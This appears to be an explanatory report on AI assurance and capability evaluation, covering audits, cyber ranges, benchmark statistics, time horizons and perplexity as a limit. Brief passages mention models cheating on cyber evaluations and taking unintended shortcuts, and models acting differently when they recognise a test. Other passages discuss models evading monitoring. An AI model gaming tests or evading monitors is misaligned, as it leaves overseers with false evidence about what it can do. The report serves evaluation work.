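# Auditing and Evaluating AI Capabilities: Methods, Measurement Gaps and the Assurance Industry

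## What AI assurance is and who provides it

AI assurance is the work of checking claims about what an AI system can do and how safely its developer runs it, so that people who cannot check for themselves can rely on the result. These people might include a hospital that buys the system, the hospital's insurer and the regulator that oversees both. The systems are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write software, answer questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists developers, the firms that deploy their systems and outside specialists among those who can do the checking. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from accounting, where auditors examine a company's books for its investors.

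### The basic terms

One example can carry the definitions. A developer says that its model cannot, unaided, break into a well-defended company network.

The statement is about a capability, meaning what a system can do under some realistic set-up rather than what it usually does. Commercial models come with safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests and filters that block them. A model that refuses every request to attack a network may still have the skill to do it, so its refusals are not evidence that it "cannot".

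An evaluation is a procedure that produces evidence about a system's capabilities or behaviour. To test how well a model can attack networks, evaluators often use a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model tries to break through. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models this way. Experts build its ranges from computers, services and security holes, which AISI arranges into a chain of attack steps.

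Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the computing power used in a training run as an example of something an outsider might verify. For the network claim, a verifier would check whether the developer ran the tests it describes, on the model that customers get, and whether the results came out as reported. Verification requires a claim to check, whereas AISI can evaluate a model even if the developer has claimed nothing about it.

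An audit is an independent assessment that verifies claims and judges systems and practices against stated criteria. Beyond checking test results, an auditor would ask whether the company repeats its tests after each update, who decides whether to release a model after a bad result, and whether the company keeps a stronger model for its own use. A sound audit produces assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim, and the assessor passes that confidence on to the people who rely on that claim.

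Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditing of this depth did not yet exist for the most advanced systems, although they counted a few outside reviews as early examples of its lowest grade. Some of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits or profit from them, which is a reason to treat their case for more auditing with caution, but their definitions do not depend on that case.

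### From measurement to decision

An evaluator measures some property of an AI system, and the developer makes a claim based on the measurement. An assessor then gives an opinion on the claim, and a relying party uses that opinion to make a decision. Any of these steps can go wrong even if the others are done well.

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. By December the institute had a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models finished it without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.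 Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

After that, no developer could comfortably make the network claim about GPT-6.2 Astra. About GPT-5.6 Sol it might. Suppose, then, that the developer's sentence concerns GPT-5.6 Sol and rests on its failures at Zero Energy. (The sentence is invented; the results are real.)

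The measurement itself may be wrong. Evaluators cap the computation a model may use on a task, and AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap changes the capability they measure. A model may therefore fail repeatedly only because it ran out of computation. A model can also succeed without the skill being tested, by taking a shortcut its testers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Thesis9 points out that a setup error at Zero Energy gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If a measurement is wrong, a developer that words its claim carefully, an assessor that reasons well from the numbers and a buyer that acts sensibly can all still be mistaken.

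A correct measurement can also be used to support too broad a claim. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on one simulated network, and real networks differ in their software, their layout and the mistakes their administrators have made. Zero Energy also had no security team watching it. The lack of a security team does little to weaken a claim that a model can't break in, since a model that fails when nobody is watching should do no better when somebody is. But it is a serious problem for the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-defended network.

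The choice of test matters as much. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reports the model's results on a set of hacking challenges involving real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. If a developer quoted only the last figure, it would be accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that company networks were safe, even though this is one of the two models that got through Zero Energy every time.

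Assessors can make mistakes even when the measurements are sound and the claims are careful. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. Developers keep many versions of their models, including previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An assessor who examined GPT-5.6 Sol could defend the claim that it cannot break into networks, but the same claim about "the company's models" would be very doubtful, because the company also has GPT-6.2 Astra. An assessor's opinion can also become outdated without any change to the model, if the developer connects the model to a new tool or loosens a filter.

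The relying party can misuse even a correct opinion. The developer's claim covered only what the model could do "unaided". A hospital would have misread that claim if it concluded that no attacker could use the model against it, since a skilled person working with the model might succeed where the model alone fails. A relying party can also use an opinion after it has gone out of date. In April 2026 an assessor could truthfully have written that no model AISI had tested could reliably get through even a weakly defended network, but a bank still relying on that opinion in December would have been badly out of date.

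People can also overreact to the Zero Energy result. AISI tested the model with its safeguards switched off, so the result does not show that anyone with the public version can break into a real company. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. That advice fits the evidence, because defenders have to plan for what an attacker's model might be able to do, even if the public product's safeguards would block it.

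### Developer, assessor, relying party

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), a national edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, lists at least three parties to every assurance engagement: a responsible party, a practitioner and the intended users. In AI these are the developer, the assessor and the relying party. The assessor's conclusion has to raise the confidence of someone other than the developer, so a consultant who tests a model and advises only the company that built it is not providing assurance in this sense, though the work may be useful.

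In accounting terms, an assessment is an attestation engagement when the developer runs the tests and the assessor checks the results, and a direct engagement when the assessor runs the tests. AISI's work on Zero Energy resembles a direct engagement. An outside review of a developer's own risk report is closer to attestation, and the assessor starts from the tests the developer chose.

Both kinds need criteria for judging the subject. Under the standard, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Reliable" means that different assessors who apply them in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results. "Well-defended" is too vague to meet that requirement, because one assessor might take it to mean up-to-date software and strong passwords, and another a security team on duty all night. The developer would have to specify the controls, the monitoring,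 the attacking model's computing budget and the number of attempts. Promising less assurance would not solve the problem, because a lighter engagement needs equally precise criteria.

Assessors may work inside or outside the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal team that reports directly to the board and is designed to have unrestricted access to internal information. The developer's testing team checks whether the model can break into a network, while internal auditors check whether those tests reflect the model's real behaviour, whether the controls on access to unreleased models work, and whether a manager can override a decision to hold back a release. Internal auditing dates from the 1930s and is standard in listed companies and financial firms.

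Internal auditors see a great deal, but they usually work for the company they judge. Third-party auditors have less stake in the launch date but usually see far less. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of AI models get only the access that ordinary users have. They still favour outsiders, because a developer that competes on speed has a reason to find its own precautions sufficient. *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage's post announcing a non-profit that studies and pilots AI audits, argues that companies should not be left to judge their own safety, whether AI is an ordinary technology or an unusually dangerous one. The two kinds of auditor complement each other, because an internal auditor may know of a stronger unreleased model that no outsider has heard of, while an outsider may be readier to publish a conclusion that the board dislikes.

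### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance by how much work the practitioner does before endorsing a claim. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, while for limited assurance they do less and accept a higher risk. The wording of the conclusion also depends on the level. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a Kenyan accounting institute's guide to a newer standard for sustainability reports, describes a positive form for reasonable assurance and a negative form for limited assurance.

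For the network claim, the positive form would be roughly "In our opinion, this model cannot break into a network that meets the listed criteria." The negative form would be "Nothing has come to our attention that leads us to believe the developer's statement is materially wrong." The two sound much alike to a layperson, but the negative one may be based on little more than questions to staff and a look at aggregated results.

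Accountants split the risk of a wrong conclusion into three parts. Inherent risk is the chance that a claim is wrong to begin with. Control risk is the chance that the developer's own checks fail to catch the error, and detection risk is the chance that the assessor's procedures also miss it. The assessor directly influences only detection risk. Claims that a model cannot do something carry a high inherent risk because tests can easily understate ability, so an assessor has to do more work to reach the same confidence in them.

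Even reasonable assurance is less than certainty, since practitioners test selectively and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Limited assurance ranges widely, from barely more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable, so the report must summarise what the practitioner did. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, an assessor who cannot gather enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. This rule matters for AI because switching would otherwise be tempting when developers restrict access. Brundage and colleagues have adapted the two accounting levels into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

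### Who assesses today

Several kinds of organisation do some part of AI assurance work. The non-profit METR, for instance, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. The British Standards Institution (BSI) sells a service that checks whether an AI system performs as intended, and the AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard that lets insurers take audits into account.

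| Assessor | Current example | What it yields | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | Anthropic's sabotage risk report | A claim with the company's evidence | Brundage and colleagues |
| Government institutes | AISI's Zero Energy test | A measurement from outside the company | AISI |
| Non-profit evaluators | METR's review of Anthropic's report | An opinion on the company's claim | Brundage and colleagues |
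| Private testing firms | Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra | A measurement from outside the company | Irregular |
| Accounting and certification firms | BSI's algorithm auditing service | A check of algorithms, models and data sets | UK government |
| Insurers' partners | The AI Underwriting Company's proposed standard | A basis for better terms on audited models | Brundage and colleagues |

A buyer can easily mistake one of these products for another. Developers display security certificates such as SOC 2 on their websites, but these cover how a company protects its own systems and data, not what its model could do to somebody else's network. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that current assurance covers a developer's governance as a whole. The field is also small and closely connected. The AI Underwriting Company, for example, helps fund Brundage's institute, though no single donor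 supplies most of the institute's money.

### Why outsiders cannot simply read the results

Developers could publish more than they do, and Brundage and colleagues think they should. The documents that accompany new models often leave out the test methods and sometimes the names of the outside evaluators. But developers cannot make public much of the evidence that would settle the network claim. A full record of a successful attack would show others how to repeat it. Details of how a company trains its models are trade secrets. Some models are never released outside the company, so testing its public products cannot reveal what those models can do.

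Published results take skill to interpret. The phrase "every completed run" leaves open how many runs did not finish. Testers had switched off the safeguards, which matters a great deal to someone worried about what ordinary customers could do, but very little to someone worried about a stolen copy of the model, since a thief could run it without safeguards. In AISI's chart of progress through The Last Ones, the lines for some older models average 15 runs up to a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) but only 5 runs beyond it, so a bend in the line may come from the smaller sample.

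Few buyers employ anyone who would know to ask. An assessor with access can study the confidential record and publish a conclusion without revealing the attack or the trade secrets. According to the UK government, even professional assurance firms report difficulty getting this access, because the companies they examine worry about commercial confidentiality or do not know what they would need to hand over.

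## Benchmark scores: what they measure and how uncertain they are

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluator chooses the tasks, runs the model on each one, marks every run as a success or a failure, and calculates the share of successes, which is the score. Anyone relying on the score needs to know how much of it is luck and whether the tasks measure the ability that the developer's claim is about.

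### The margin of error

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample. A test of hacking skill might contain 200 tasks out of the countless ones its authors could have written, and a different 200 would give a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. If the evaluator drew the tasks at random and independently, it is

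SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of successes and n is the number of tasks. For a model that succeeds on 60% of 200 tasks, this gives √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the result is 60% plus or minus about 7 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks.

The formula is inaccurate for very small samples, which are common when each run is long and expensive. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, and an exact calculation gives a 95% interval of 7% to 65% for its success rate.

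The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone. If two models each take their own set of 200 tasks and score around 60%, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference has a standard error of √2 times that, or about 4.9 points. The scores therefore have to differ by nearly 10 points before the evaluator can rule out chance at the usual 95% level.

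Evaluators can compare two models much more precisely by giving both the same tasks and comparing the results task by task, because both models then face the same mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose model A solves 120 of 200 tasks and model B solves 132, a gap of 6 points. If the models had been given separate sets of tasks, the margin of error on that gap would be more than 9 points. On shared tasks, only those that one model solved and the other failed affect the gap. If B solved 20 that A failed and A solved 8 that B failed, the margin of error falls to about 5 points, and B's lead is probably not due to chance.

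*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a paired comparison that METR made when it moved its tests to new software. OpenAI's o3 scored 94 minutes overall on the old software and 78 on the new, on a scale explained below. The intervals, 49 to 171 minutes and 39 to 150, overlapped too much to distinguish the two results. Comparing the results task by task, however, showed that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better on the old software. METR concluded that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the prompts and tools around them.

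A score is less certain than the formula implies when tasks resemble one another. Suppose the 200 hacking tasks come in 20 families of 10, and the tasks within each family involve the same type of security hole. A model that can solve one task in a family will probably solve the others too. To account for this, statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 200 tasks then provide about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 7 points to 13.

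Repeating the same task has a similar limit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes running each task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. More runs of those tasks would have added almost no information. METR calculates its intervals by randomly resampling task families, then tasks within them, then runs within those tasks, and recalculating the result for each sample.

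### Claims that something almost never happens

Assessors often have to judge claims that a model rarely does something. For example, a developer might say that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and support this with 100 test conversations in which it gave none.

If the true rate of dangerous advice is p, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. This limit is approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A hundred clean conversations therefore rule out only rates above about 3%. Supporting the developer's claim would take about 3,000 conversations if all were clean, or about 4,700 if one contained dangerous advice.

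The same arithmetic applies to the network claim, which rests on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures at Zero Energy. Ten failures in ten attempts, for example, would be compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success there cost $50, and at that price 3,000 runs would cost $150,000.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the situations the claim covers. An error in the setup would affect all 3,000 runs, as would a change in the model's behaviour because it recognises the test.

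### NIST's statistical guidance

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report on these problems. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, NIST says evaluators often rely on unstated assumptions, mix up different measures of performance and fail to quantify uncertainty properly.

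The report separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. If a model always gives the same answers and gets 120 of 200 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is 60%, with no margin of error. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain by about 7 points either way. A hospital using the model will ask it different questions, so it should care about the generalised figure. A developer that publishes the benchmark figure with a tiny margin of error may mislead the hospital, even if that margin is correct for the benchmark.

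Keller and colleagues recommend statistical tools called generalised linear mixed models. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and the evaluator estimates both from the full table of results. The output also shows how much of the variation comes from each source. If most of it comes from differences between questions, the evaluator should write more questions, and if most comes from differences between runs of the same question, more runs will help. The difficulty estimates can also reveal a faulty question, such as one on which weak models are marked correct and strong ones are not. NIST includes buyers of AI systems among the intended readers.

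NIST also drafted broader advice for automated tests and asked for comments until 31 March 2026, as it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov, but neither document requires this.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A larger sample cannot improve it. A model could score 60% on 20,000 hacking puzzles, with a margin of error of less than a point, and the score could still be a poor guide to whether the model can attack a company.

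*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) is a systematic review of construct validity in language model benchmarks. The initial pool was 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, an AI model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers chose and examined 445 articles that each introduced a benchmark. The reviewers asked what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how answers were scored and what its creators claimed. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are school mathematics word problems, and a model gets a point if its final answer exactly matches the stored one.

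| What Bean and colleagues looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability being measured | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
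| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |

The standard error formula assumes random sampling, but 12.3% of the benchmarks in the review used only material that was easy to get, and another 27.0% relied partly on such material. One example in the review is the AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score does not predict how it will do with large numbers. For a benchmark like this, the calculated margin of error leaves out the error that comes from the choice of tasks.

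The 78.2% figure also makes the definitions look stronger than they were, because almost half of them concerned abilities whose meaning experts dispute, such as "harmlessness". About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured data format such as JSON. A model that gives the right answer in the wrong format loses the point, so the score partly measures formatting. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately or letting the model try again.

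These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers who independently examined the same 46 articles agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review also stops in 2024 and covers conference papers, so it omits most of the long tests of AI agents that government institutes and METR now run, though its questions apply to those tests too.

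Psychologists have several ways to check construct validity, and an assessor could use them on the network claim. A test has content validity if it covers every important part of the ability. A range with no staff to deceive leaves out a common way into real companies. The range has predictive validity if models that do well on it also do well against real networks, which an evaluator could study with the owners' permission. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other hacking tests, and discriminant validity if they agree less with scores from tests of other abilities. If models' hacking scores almost perfectly tracked their scores for following long instructions, the range might be measuring the ability to follow long instructions.

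### Leaked, faulty and worn-out tests

Contamination happens when a model has had access to the test material. Benchmark questions circulate on the internet, and developers train models on text from there, so a model may remember an answer instead of working it out. A model with a search tool can also look up the answer during the test, which is why NIST's draft treats internet access as an especially important choice.

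In July 2026, NIST responded with an evaluation programme that keeps its test data away from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes how researchers can contribute original datasets, on which NIST then tests leading models. Test questions are hard to keep secret because an evaluator has to send them to whoever runs the model. When METR tests open models on its private tasks, it uses only hosting companies that agree to keep no data. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes.

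Mistakes in benchmarks and their analysis are common enough to matter. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed 53 others. Some had confusing descriptions or wrong estimates of how long people take, some had scoring errors, and others let a model get credit without doing the task. In March, METR corrected an error in its statistical analysis that had affected its published results. METR reports these corrections, and a relying party should be more worried about a test whose developers have never reported any.

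Errors in a benchmark's answer key also limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020, contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score about 93%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had memorised the wrong answers.

MMLU also shows how a benchmark becomes saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Developers then largely stopped reporting it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a more recent example, from a set of 37 benchmarks that models have to answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 had saturated 4 of them, and GPT-6 Astra scored at least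 98% on 10.

An assessor can still use a saturated test to show that a model has an ability, but not to show that one model is safer than another or how far the ability extends beyond the test's hardest task.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Because tests wear out, a 2021 model and a 2026 model have often taken no useful test in common. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, offers a way to compare them. It treats each result as a contest between the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the question:

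P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. If a is 1, that chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units, 95% at three and 98% at four. The same one-unit gain adds 23 points near the middle of the curve but only 3 near the top, which is why scores on an old test barely move while models keep improving.

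Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks. Their method estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark, even though most model-benchmark pairs have no score. This works if the scores overlap enough. For example, if an old model and a middle one took an easy test, and the middle one and a new one took a hard test, the old and new models can be compared through the middle one. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index based on this work, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's own version, described in the explanatory note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, includes internal tests.

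The zero point and unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI gives the average yearly gain at the frontier as 0.6 units on one version of its scale, while *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a score of 153.99 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on another. The 95% interval for that score runs from 151.54 to 158.38, so a lead of a point or two over another model means little. In 2026 Epoch AI changed its statistical method to get better-justified intervals and to compare models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

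Conclusions about the speed of progress need more caution than rankings do. Ho and colleagues found that ability rose linearly over time, although their method used no dates. Epoch AI's later figures show the best score growing almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. This means that progress itself became almost twice as fast only if a unit near the top of the scale represents the same improvement as a unit near the bottom, which nobody can check directly.

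The index also reduces many abilities to one number, so a model that is excellent at programming and poor at planning can get the same score as one that is fairly good at both. An assessor could reasonably use the index to decide which models to test first, but would need a hacking test to assess a model's hacking ability.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in a familiar unit, time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

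METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean so that one very slow person has less influence. It then runs the model on the same tasks, checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve that relates human time to the model's chance of success. The curve has the same shape as the one in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

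P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%. The horizon for 80% success is shorter, by an amount that depends on the steepness. For a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a fairly gentle curve, the 80% horizon could be 15 minutes.

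A model's two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on tasks they can do. A model with this horizon cannot do everything a person does in two hours. The human testers come to each task without background knowledge, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in that time, rather than someone who knows the project.

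*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. It replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, fitted to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat, so tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take a few minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The flat stretch may explain part of the rapid early growth in METR's chart.

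The scale is also weak at the top, because few of the long tasks have measured human times. Of the 228 tasks in the set that METR introduced in January 2026, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 got a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. When METR moved to this set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changed tasks and random variation between runs, and less to the new software. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

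Models soon outgrew the new set as well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the main results, which are that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the length of task the best models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

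Results on the open-ended tasks were less impressive. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Software can check most of the tasks in the original set, and developers can train models intensively on tasks of that kind. METR had already found that results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work.

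*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons derived from benchmarks with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons, which adds error. The real tasks also depended on knowledge of the company, which METR's tasks deliberately avoid requiring. Even so, a gap that large is hard to explain by conversion error alone. An assessor should treat a one-week horizon as evidence about self-contained tasks with clear answers, and ask for separate evidence before accepting that a model can do a week of somebody's job.

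### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining, a measure that requires no tasks. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Later training, especially reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

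Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a text, the evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

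Researchers also call this number the loss, and lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.90 means that the model gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 41%, and 0.69 corresponds to about 50%.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects major new capabilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

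Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It keeps changing after ordinary benchmarks saturate, and it does not depend on how well an evaluator prompts the model. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. But its construct validity is doubtful. Pachocki wrote that he does not know what the new capabilities will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-risk researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity value. No one could therefore say in advance which abilities a precise limit, such as 0.70, would rule out.

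Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. As summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), loss does not show gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the measured loss by altering the training or the test format, and a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

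Kaplan's figures support the point about reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The differences between OpenAI's models are larger:

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
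| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, but o3 is 12 points ahead of it, so loss does not measure overall ability. Mowshowitz similarly observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open models that reason before answering, those with the same perplexity improved over time at 52% of the speed of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the most advanced closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

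Comparisons between companies are also difficult because each company splits words into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token. If one model divides a passage into 130 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another divides it into 180 tokens with an average loss of 0.65, both have a total loss of 117. They predict the passage equally well, but only the second would pass a limit of 0.70 per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to use the same text. At present each measures its models on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels.

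*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that, even on the same text, a more confident model can have a lower perplexity and still be less accurate. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 55% always ranks the right token first, and its loss is 0.60. Another model gives 99% to nine correct tokens out of ten, but on the tenth it gives the right token only 30% and ranks a wrong one higher. Its average loss is only 0.13, so its perplexity is lower even though it gets one token in ten wrong.

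Perplexity is most useful to an assurance provider as a warning. A sudden fall in a developer's loss would be a good reason to repeat tests that older models had failed. Perplexity cannot replace those tests, because a relying party wants to know what the finished system can do. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators would have to use tasks to measure a model's ability to evade monitoring, and a model that was never caught evading in 300 independent trials could still be evading up to 1% of the time.

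## Why a test shows a minimum, and how assessors look for the maximum

A test result shows the minimum a model can do. A model that breaks into a simulated network without cheating clearly can do so, but one that fails may either lack the skill or have been given a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Margins of error do not account for these faults in testing, because they describe only how much the result would vary if testers repeated the test in the same way.

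How much a failure is worth depends on how good the test is at bringing out an ability that exists. If e is the chance that it does so, then

P(able | failed) = P(able) × (1 − e) / [P(able) × (1 − e) + 1 − P(able)]

Suppose an assessor starts out thinking it equally likely that a model can or can't break into a certain network. Let e be the chance that the testers would get the model to succeed if it were able to. If e is 60%, a failed test lowers the probability that the model is able from 50% to 29%. If e is 95%, the probability falls to 5%. A genuine success shows that the model is able, whatever e is. The model's score doesn't reveal e, so the assessor has to estimate it from how hard the testers tried.

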